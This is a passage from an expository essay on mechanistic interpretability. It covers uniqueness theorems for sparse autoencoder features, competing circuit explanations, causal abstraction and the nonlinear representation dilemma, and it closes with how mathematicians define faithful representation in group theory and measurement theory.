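Here x is a text and f(x) is the activation it produces. The list z(x) gives the strength of each of M features, none of them negative, and the columns of A are the features' directions. M can be much larger than the number of dimensions. This is the additive picture from the linear representation hypothesis, but it states explicitly that at most K features are active for any text and that together they account for the whole activation.

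The theory requires the features to be recoverable, meaning that anyone who knows A can work out z(x) from f(x). Two different lists with at most K active features must therefore never give the same or nearly the same activation. The two-neuron example fails for K = 2, because the recipe's activation can be read as either "cookery" or "French plus sport". Recovery requires any 2K of the directions to be linearly independent, which for K = 2 takes at least four dimensions.

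The features must also be rich, meaning that for every choice of K features, there are possible texts in which exactly those features are active, in proportions that vary freely. If the features for trees and sidewalks were always active together, in the same proportion, one direction could represent both, and there would be no reason to split it.

Theorem 1 concerns a rival dictionary, meaning another set of directions and strengths that reproduces every activation exactly and also allows recovery. The rival is "efficient" if any one of these holds:

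- it has the same number of entries and the same maximum number active on any text
- it has a lower maximum number active
- it has fewer entries, and its maximum number active is less than 2K

The theorem shows that every efficient rival dictionary is the original with its entries reordered. A shorter dictionary must therefore use at least twice as many entries on some text. The proof is correct, and Peng and colleagues have published a version that the proof checker Lean has verified.

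Leask and colleagues' nine coloured shapes use one entry at a time, where separate colours and shapes use two. A single "blue square" direction is enough there because each shape has exactly one colour at a fixed strength, so the example isn't rich. If blue and square could vary independently, two units of blue with one of square would point in a different direction from one of blue with two of square, and no single direction could reproduce both. The example is therefore not a counterexample, and both arguments are sound because they apply to different kinds of feature.

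### Recovery

Theorem 1 describes a complete dictionary, but any real SAE is probably much smaller. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, applies to these smaller SAEs. It assumes that the postulate holds, that the SAE uses the right K, and that training brings its error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Under these assumptions, an SAE with m latents approximately recovers the most common features in its training data. The guarantee covers any feature whose frequency is greater than a constant times the combined frequency of all the features ranked below the m-th. A larger SAE also recovers less common features from the same ranking.

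Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. Allowed very few words, this person might invent "sidewalktree", which saves a word on most days. But a tree on its own would then be a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than having separate words for the two things. So once trees and sidewalks sometimes appear apart, the person has a reason to use "tree" and "sidewalk" instead.

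The theory also has an explanation for splitting. A small SAE may learn "molecules", directions that mix several atomic features. For example, a network might have a general feature for pets and narrower ones for dogs and cats. With one latent for all three, an SAE learns a direction that is mostly "pet" and is active on both animals. With two, the best it can do is learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on pets in general. With three, it can learn each feature separately, and the general latent comes back. Someone who compared only the first two sizes would wrongly conclude that "pet" had split permanently.

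### Three tests

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search.

If larger SAEs get further down the same list of features, the features a small SAE finds should reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match at all five larger sizes.

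SAEs trained on different texts should also learn the same features when those features occur often in both. With 16,384 latents, pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, mostly gave no matches and never more than 15%. Most pairs had some training texts in common, which increases the overlap between SAEs but should also increase it for principal component analysis.

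The remaining test looked for general features that disappear and return as the SAE gets larger. In the smallest Gemini SAE, one latent was active on most words beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" was active on only 24% of the "ab" words, because another latent was active on them instead. With 131,072 latents, the figure rose back to 95%.

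This looks like the predicted pattern, but the largest SAE also had more active latents per text than the smaller ones, 128 rather than 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. That fits the theory, in which too few latents or too few active latents can cause molecules, but it means the return of "a" isn't good evidence about the effect of size.

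### How each side counts

The two sides report very different figures for stability, partly because they compare different things. The table shows their main results together.

| Network | What changed | Latents | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Seed | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | Seed | 131,000 | 30% |
| Gemini embedding | Seed | 512 | 91.8% |
| Gemini embedding | Seed | 4,096 | 87.0% |
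| Gemini embedding | Seed | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Gemini embedding | Size | 4,096 | 72.6% |
| Nemotron embedding | Size | 4,096 | 69.4% |

Peng and colleagues also ran the seed test. With 32,768 latents, 54.5% matched, which isn't far from the 42% Paulo and Belrose found for an SAE of the same size on another kind of network. Both found that the matched share falls as SAEs grow, which Paulo and Belrose take to mean that SAEs diverge with scale. But for the Gemini SAEs, the number of matched latents rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Both trends would appear if larger SAEs learned more common features but added unstable ones even faster, which is roughly what the recovery principle predicts. At least in the bigger SAEs, latents that were active more often were also more likely to have matches at every larger size. Paulo and Belrose saw a similar tendency across seeds, though many of their unmatched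 latents were active quite often.

The rules for a match differ too. Peng and colleagues look for the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and don't require the encoders to agree. This rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matches when they looked for each latent's nearest neighbour.

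A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for matching atoms. A direction halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so a "sidewalktree" latent would pass as a match for "tree". One of the molecules that Peng and colleagues describe, in the Gemini SAE with 2,048 latents, is 0.85 parts "ab" to 0.36 parts "a", and it would count as a match for the "ab" latent in the largest SAE. Some of the 70% that persist may therefore be mixtures. As a check, comparing when latents are active instead of where they point gives 59.7% and 66.4%, so most features still persist, though this measure also depends on a threshold.

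Neither side's results transfer easily to the other's networks. Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose studied activations from inside language models that predict the next word. Peng and colleagues studied finished embeddings, and say that residual stream activations are a natural next step. On their theory, the Einstein latent is a molecule from an SAE that was too small or had too few active latents, about 42 per position. They report that the directions for two-letter prefixes were much closer to right angles in the largest Gemini SAE than in one a quarter of the size, as they should be if molecules are breaking up. A sharper test would be to train a meta-SAE on the largest SAE's directions, since it should be able to decompose them very little if they are atoms.

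### What the theorem doesn't prove

Theorem 1 proves that if an exact, sparse and rich decomposition exists, no other efficient decomposition does. It doesn't prove that any network has one, and Peng and colleagues point out that such a strong conclusion could equally be a reason to doubt the postulate. SAEs always leave some error, and a 2024 test on GPT-4 showed that the missing part mattered a good deal to the model's predictions. That part may consist of rarer features that a larger SAE would find, or of something that no list of directions captures.

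Of the conditions, richness seems the least likely to hold for real features. It requires every combination of K features to be possible, including "cheddar" without "cheese". A feature that is never active without another violates this condition. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of roughly this kind in their largest Gemini SAE, such as jazz and John Coltrane.

Their Theorem 3 deals with such hierarchies, and its conclusion is weaker. Let c be the direction for cheese and d the direction for cheddar, and take a text with strengths 3 and 2:

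3c + 2d = 5c + 2(d − c)

The right-hand side describes the same activation with a stronger cheese feature and a different cheddar direction, "cheddar minus cheese". The same features are active on the same texts either way, so the number of active features doesn't change. So for features in a hierarchy, the theory determines when each one is active but not its direction. That may be enough to find which texts contain a feature, but it isn't enough to steer a model by adding a direction, because adding d and adding d − c would do different things.

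Circles are harder because the four directions include opposites, which cancel out, so the strengths can't be recovered. Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes can arise from ordinary features that tend to be active together, and they recover the shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents. This shows that their theory can describe a curve, but not that the network's own units are the latents rather than the curve.

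The right value of K for a real network is also unknown, and a badly chosen K could hide a canonical list that exists. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 latents active per input but only 23.4% with 50. In Peng and colleagues' own simulations, a poor choice of K did less harm.

### Would a unique list tell us what its entries mean?

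If all the conditions hold and the largest Gemini SAE has found the dictionary, then its latent 10,077 is one of the network's features, not just one convenient direction among many. Peng and colleagues label this latent "Food", based on texts such as "Food in England" and "Culinary diplomacy". They say that labels like this are interpretations, not independent ground truth.

The theorem can settle what the vehicles of representation are but not their content, because its proof uses only geometry and the number of active features. It would apply to any function of the right form, even an untrained one. A unique z(x) specifies exactly how strongly each feature is active on every input. That is valuable, but the same kind of information didn't settle whether the classifier's direction represented "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse".

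Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature's recurrence across training runs doesn't validate its meaning. If a researcher labels a latent "dog" when it really tracks collars, an SAE trained with a new seed may well find it again, and a researcher may well give it the same wrong label.

Some evidence suggests that the network's groupings differ from ours. Bolik and colleagues measured how many active latents each word shared with the name of its category, then compared the results with people's judgements of how typical each item is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most categories, the two rankings were almost unrelated. Overlap between latents also sorted words into human categories no better than the raw activations did.

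Critics of the strong feature hypothesis add that some parts of a computation may not represent anything about the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value isn't a fact about the text. A network could have a feature of this kind, and reading the texts that activate it wouldn't reveal its purpose. A network might also act on knowledge that no single feature represents.

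Even a correct label can leave most of a network's method unexplained. We can know that a network uses an Arabic feature to recognise Arabic without knowing how it does so. One such feature might respond only to the letters, and another to the grammar as well. The two would be active in nearly all the same places in an ordinary collection of text, but they would differ on Persian, which uses almost the same script with a different grammar.

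## Can incompatible explanations of one network all be faithful?

To explain how a network computes a feature and how later layers use it, researchers look for an algorithm, a short series of steps from input to output, and try to locate each step in the network. Just as SAEs trained with different seeds produce different lists of latents, several algorithms can fit the same network, and some of them seem to contradict each other.

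### Matching the steps

An explanation can give the right outputs but get the steps wrong. Suppose two programs both sort the list 3, 2, 1. After one swap, a program that swaps neighbours has 2, 3, 1, while a program that swaps the smallest number into first place has 1, 2, 3. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the network's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs.

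On one view, a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, called its ur-explanation. This consists of the network's computations over its learned representations, and the researcher's job is to extract it. If this view is right, interpretability has a single correct target, because training fixes the ur-explanation before anyone studies the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that physics predicts new observations so accurately that its success would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. They first argue that networks predict new data so well that their internal computations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts a network's activations very well at every layer, it would be a strange coincidence if the network worked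 in some other way. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique.

This gives some reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly right, but not that it is the only right one. If two explanations predict the activations equally well, their success supports both. The complete record of a network's arithmetic is an explanation that matches its activations perfectly, but it is too long to help anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that compress the computation, and they accept that the right amount of compression depends on the explanation's purpose. Monitoring a model may require less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe. So even a network with a single ur-explanation could have many good explanations at different levels of detail, and these needn't conflict.

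### A replacement layer with a different mechanism

Researchers often simplify a network by replacing a layer with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the layer's output from its input. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes a case where a transcoder gets the outputs right by a different mechanism than the layer uses.

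The layer in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It does this with two units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so −0.4 becomes 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that responded to this list and produced the same list as output, although the layer itself doesn't treat the list differently from any other. Training rewards a transcoder for having few active latents, and this one latent replaced three active ones.

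Suppose the extra latent's activity is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and the transcoder adds this amount to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list the activity is 3 − 2 = 1, so the outputs are correctly 1, 1, 1. If we lower the third number to 0.9, the real layer outputs 1, 1, 0.9. If the extra latent is still the only active one, the transcoder outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. So the transcoder can match the layer on the repeated list and still mispredict the effect of a small change to that list.

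This transcoder could also count as explanatorily faithful on its training data, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition compares states at each layer, and the transcoder matches the layer's input and output even though it computes the output differently. Olah points out that replacing layers one step at a time limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, but the example shows that they can still diverge somewhat.

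Olah suggests penalising the transcoder during training when small changes in the input affect its outputs differently from the layer's. In the toy model this removed the memorised latent, although some other latents were still slightly off. Olah doesn't think a transcoder for a real model should match the layer's responses perfectly, because superposition probably adds interference to them that isn't worth reproducing.

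### Two routes to the same output

Changing the network and observing the effect also helps when there is more than one way to reach the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the evidence in interpretability often fits several explanations equally well, and that this is a deeper problem than statistical flukes. The title refers to a 2009 study that demonstrated such a fluke. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

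Its example is a system whose input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as an explanation of some behaviour. They commonly test it by switching off everything else, which here means setting the other components to 0.

| | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 | Y when X = 0 and we set A to 1 | Y when X = 0 and we set B to 1 |
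|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the system unchanged. We can distinguish the circuits by setting one component at a time. When X is 0 and we set A to 1, the system outputs 1, but {B} still gives 0 because it leaves A out. Only {A, B} is right in every column, but preferring the smallest circuit excludes it.

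The explanations {A} and {B} are both true if we take them to mean that A alone is enough to produce the output and that B alone is enough. They conflict only if we take each to describe the whole mechanism, and then both are false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that researchers should declare which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The paper holds that no set of choices is correct for every purpose, but once researchers have chosen, the network determines which explanations do best. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. Adding questions can shrink, but never enlarge, the set of explanations that answer every question correctly.

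Someone who believes that each network implements one true algorithm can accept all this, since they would still need evidence that singles the algorithm out. That evidence is harder to find in a large network than in the example, where we knew that there were two routes and how to separate them. A backup route in a large network might operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

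### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested how common such ties are in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two algorithms always give the same output but compute different intermediate values.

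Méloux and colleagues went through the possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, which give part of a network the values it would have had on a different input. If the placement is right, the output should change as the algorithm requires. 159 placements passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

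As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

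The circuit counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit by running it without the rest of the network, the test that couldn't separate {A} from {B}. They also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so a circuit and a larger one containing it could both count. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed interventions. But the interventions for each placement targeted only the neurons it assigned to its own algorithm, so rival placements didn't all face the same tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. This stricter standard would rule out {A} and {B}, and it might rule out many of the XOR explanations too.

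### Causal abstraction

The theory behind interchange interventions is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. They describe both the system and the algorithm as sets of variables that cause one another to take certain values. A map τ translates the system's states into the algorithm's states, and a map ω translates interventions on the system into interventions on the algorithm. The system implements the algorithm if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

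τ(system after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

We get the same result whether we intervene on the system and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it.

In one of their examples, an algorithm checks whether a equals b and whether c equals d, and outputs "yes" if the two answers are the same. In a small network that implements it, two hidden units compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), which are equal only when a equals b. We can translate "these units are equal" as "the first pair matches". With inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match and the output is "yes". If we then set the two units to 1 and 0, the values they would have if a were 1 and b were 0, this translates as "the first pair doesn't match". The algorithm's output would change to "no", so the network's output must also change to "no" for the translation to be faithful.

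Neurons in real networks rarely match an algorithm's variables so neatly. Researchers therefore train a map that re-describes the activations, so that intervening on the new description has the effects the algorithm predicts. They usually allow only linear maps, and so assume that the network stores each variable along some set of directions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that, under five assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task:

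- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, an arbitrary map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can assign them whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. Every output is also reachable from each layer, so the map can turn any intervention into activations that produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

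The experiments show that people can sometimes find such a map. They used Pythia language models on sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The algorithm checks the order in which the names occur and then picks the right one. With a flexible nonlinear map, the interventions had the predicted effect on held-out sentences 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. In a small network with random weights, doing a version of the matching task above, the figure was over 80%.

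On the matching task, the nonlinear maps never got much above 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps weren't powerful enough. But in the random language models, the map must have supplied the connection between name order and the answer, because those models hadn't been trained.

### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers reached a similar conclusion about physical objects decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every program of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program alternates between ON and OFF. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state at each of four successive moments. If we call the first and third states "ON" and the second and fourth "OFF", the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly suggested that the wall behind him was running the word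 processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements must have the same structure as the program. If they were right, we would learn almost nothing about a brain or a network by saying that it computes something.

David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if it would also have matched the program from other starting states. Labeling four actual states of a rock doesn't show that it would. Chalmers also required separate parts of the object to correspond to separate parts of the program's state, with matching causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes this reply more precise by requiring the translation to hold under interventions.

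Sutter and colleagues' result shows that this reply isn't sufficient. Their random networks respond to the tested interventions as the algorithm requires, so they pass a test that the rock fails. But the interpreter can still choose almost any translation, as with the rock. Geiger and colleagues recognise that we then have to decide which maps to allow, and they point out that this decision affects claims about representation. A state's content often depends on its causal role, and the algorithm we attribute to a system helps to determine which states have causal roles. If a flexible map lets a random network implement the algorithm for names, we could also say that one of its states represents the order of the names.

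If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss information that the network stores in other ways, but if they allow every map, almost any explanation passes the test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they compare this problem to the unresolved argument over how powerful a probe should be.

The choice of linear maps isn't arbitrary, though, because later layers can easily read whatever a linear map picks out. The results also depend on what the network has learned, not only on the type of map. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment on names, linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task. Geiger and colleagues recommend judging such choices by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict, which a lookup table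 for known inputs would do badly.

Even with simple translations, two explanations can remain. Geiger and colleagues compare the matching algorithm with an alternative that works out whether the first pair matches, but works out the final answer directly from all four inputs and outputs it. Each can be translated into the other without losing anything, because the second pair matches exactly when the first pair's result agrees with the final answer. They differ in what counts as changing a single variable. If we change only "the first pair matches", the output changes in the original algorithm but not in the alternative, where we would have to change two variables together to get the same effect. A researcher who treats individual neurons as the natural units could find that only one of the algorithms fits a given network, while one who accepts any reversible re-description would count them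 as the same computation described in two ways.

### Tests on language models

Two studies from 2026 looked for competing explanations in language models. One of them, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), responded to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The demonstration shows that this group of neurons matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 or whether a different group would work as well.

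Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions took two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz set the neurons to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Doing the same with random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B.

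Two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. These subsets look like the circuits {A} and {B}, but there may be a simpler explanation, because Yavuz also found that the neurons' effects mostly added up and that only about 1% of pairs interacted noticeably. Suppose eight neurons each push the model equally hard towards "Simba", and four pushes are enough to change the answer. Any four will work, including two groups that don't overlap, yet there is only one mechanism. This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, since fewer pushes would then be needed. Yavuz calls the link with confidence exploratory, because the threshold for a confident answer came from looking at some of the results.

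A group of neurons can seem to explain more than it does. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The preference depended on a signal from these neurons, but the signal was nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular city.

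Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether competent analysts would find the same circuit if they made different reasonable choices. The task was again to complete sentences with the right name, using GPT-2 small. Mahale varied settings such as the measure of success, the method of switching off components and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread.

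Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that early layers were responsible for the behaviour, and the next most common was that late layers were. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

Some of this variation is expected when analysts ask different questions. In the two-route system, {A} passes a test of whether a circuit is enough on its own, but fails a test of whether removing it stops the behaviour. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only the layers that circuits of the same size pointed to, disagreement was 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to be confident of agreeing.

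The study is better evidence about current practice than about whether equally faithful explanations conflict. More than half of the circuits came from combinations that used one particular measure. Only 0.3% of combinations using that measure failed the quality threshold, compared with between 63% and 78% for the other measures. Many of the conflicting circuits may therefore be poor explanations. The results also come from one small model and one task.

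### Comparing explanations without writing them down

Two explanations that correctly predict the effect of every intervention can't disagree about those effects. They can still use different variables, as the two matching algorithms do, or different levels of detail. Before calling them incompatible, we need to know which differences matter. Uniqueness theorems in measurement theory address a similar question by specifying which changes of scale make no difference.

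Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers ask whether two models work in the same way without first writing down how either works. Sun and Toneva create variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so the variants should share the original's interpretation. They then measure how close two models are by how well a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's. The score is 0 if each model's variants are consistently closer to one another than to the other model. It is 1 if they are closer only half the time, because the activations then don't indicate that the models work differently.

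They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and made 100 neural networks from each program. Pairs of networks from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. On the task of completing sentences with names, scores averaged at least 0.73 within each of two model families, Pythia and GPT-2, but 0.13 between the families. Earlier studies had likewise found one circuit across GPT-2 models and a different one across Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a large one.

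The method doesn't fully avoid the problem of competing circuits. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components didn't matter, and for this they used circuits that earlier researchers had found. Mahale's results for GPT-2 small suggest that other reasonable settings would have produced a different circuit, and so different variants. Measuring similarity with linear transformations also relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

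Equivalence also depends on the level of description. Sorting a list in ascending order and sorting it in descending order are different procedures if we follow every step, but the same strategy if we only ask whether the network sorts or counts. Sun and Toneva found that defining equivalence without choosing a level leads to pathological results, so their definition requires choosing one first.

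## What does faithful representation mean in mathematics?

Sun and Toneva had to choose a level of description before they could say whether two networks work the same way. Mathematicians make a similar choice when they represent one thing by another, but they usually state the choice exactly and can often prove what follows from it. In the simplest cases they know precisely what they are representing, but in others they disagree about the target or start from an informal idea that nobody has yet made exact.

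### Rotations and a group

A group is a collection of elements with an associative rule for combining any two of them. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The cyclic group of order five has the elements 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. To combine two elements, we add them and subtract 5 if the total is 5 or more, so 3 + 4 = 2. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 2 is 3.

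A representation of this group assigns to each element g an invertible linear transformation ρ(g), such as a rotation of the plane. Combining two elements must match carrying out their transformations one after the other:

ρ(g + h) = ρ(g)ρ(h)

A representation is faithful if it sends distinct elements to distinct transformations. For a group, we only need to check that no element other than the identity goes to the transformation that leaves everything in place. This is enough because if two different elements g and h went to the same transformation, then g combined with the inverse of h, which is not the identity, would also leave everything in place.

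Suppose we assign a rotation of 72 degrees to the element 1. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the element 2 must get 144 degrees, and so on. Five steps make 360 degrees, which brings us back to the start, as the group requires. We could equally well assign 144 degrees to the element 1.

| Element | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation A | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Representation B | 0° | 144° | 288° | 72° | 216° |

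Both representations are faithful, because no rotation appears twice in a row of the table. Two representations are equivalent if one change of coordinates turns the first into the second for every element at once. A and B are not equivalent, because the element 1 has a different trace in each. The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and it stays the same under any change of coordinates. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the trace for the element 1 is 2 cos 72° ≈ 0.618 in A and 2 cos 144° ≈ −1.618 in B. Rotating by 72 degrees clockwise instead of anticlockwise does give a representation equivalent to A, because a reflection of the plane turns one into the other. Every faithful representation of this group in the plane is equivalent to either A or B.

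Neither A nor B is the correct one. The group has no angles in it, so the fifth of a full turn that A assigns to the element 1 is a property of A, not of the group. In the group, five 1s combine to give the identity, and this holds in both A and B.

"Faithful" here means that different elements get different rotations, not that the representation is accurate. If we assign the rotation of 0 degrees to all five elements, the equation still holds, so this is a representation, but it is unfaithful because it loses every distinction between the elements. If we assign 72 degrees to 1 and 100 degrees to 2, the equation fails, because two turns of 72 degrees make 144. Algebraists would say this second assignment isn't a representation at all, rather than calling it an inaccurate one. Their definition therefore doesn't allow for misrepresentation, whereas Harding and others require that a network's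 internal states be able to misrepresent.

### Numbers for temperature

Measurement theory asks how numbers can represent quantities such as length and temperature. In the standard treatment, which David Krantz and colleagues published in 1971, the target is a set of physical relations that we can observe before we assign any numbers. For example, we can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer rod.

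A representation theorem shows that if comparisons between objects, such as which of two rods is longer, obey certain rules, then there is a way to assign numbers to the objects that matches those comparisons. Longer rods get larger numbers, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. A uniqueness theorem shows how much the valid assignments can differ. For rods, any two differ only by a positive multiplier, as lengths in metres and feet do.

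Suppose that for temperature we can tell which of two objects is hotter and which of two gaps in temperature is larger, but we can't lay temperatures end to end. The representation theorem for this case gives a scale φ on which larger gaps get larger differences. The uniqueness theorem says that the other scales that work are exactly those of the form

φ′ = αφ + β, where α is positive

Fahrenheit is related to Celsius by F = αC + β, with α = 1.8 and β = 32. When the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the Celsius number doubles, but the Fahrenheit number goes from 50 to 68, a ratio of only 1.36. Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if switching between permitted scales never changes whether it is true, so "twice as hot" is not meaningful here. Ratios of differences are meaningful, because subtracting removes β and dividing removes α. For example, the rise from 20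 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees, which also have a ratio of 2. We can apply the same test to statements about directions in a network once we specify which changes of coordinates are permitted.

Ratios of temperatures become meaningful if we require the scale to match more of physics. An ideal heat engine takes heat from a hot body and gives some of it to a cold one, and the ratio of the two amounts of heat equals the ratio of the bodies' temperatures, as long as we measure temperature from absolute zero. This fixes the zero point and leaves only the size of the unit to choose. Our two temperatures are 283.15 and 293.15 kelvins, so the warmer one is about 3.5% higher. We can use the theorems to work out which scales are faithful to a given set of relations, but we have to decide which relations to include.

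### Which sets are the numbers?

Measurement theory takes numbers as given, but philosophers disagree about what numbers are. In the mid-twentieth century, the dominant view was that set theory is the foundation of mathematics and every mathematical object is a set. If so, the number 3 must be some set. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Their parents then tell them which of the sets they already know are the numbers. Both start with 1 as the set whose only member is the empty set, ∅.

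| Number | Ernie's set | Johnny's set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

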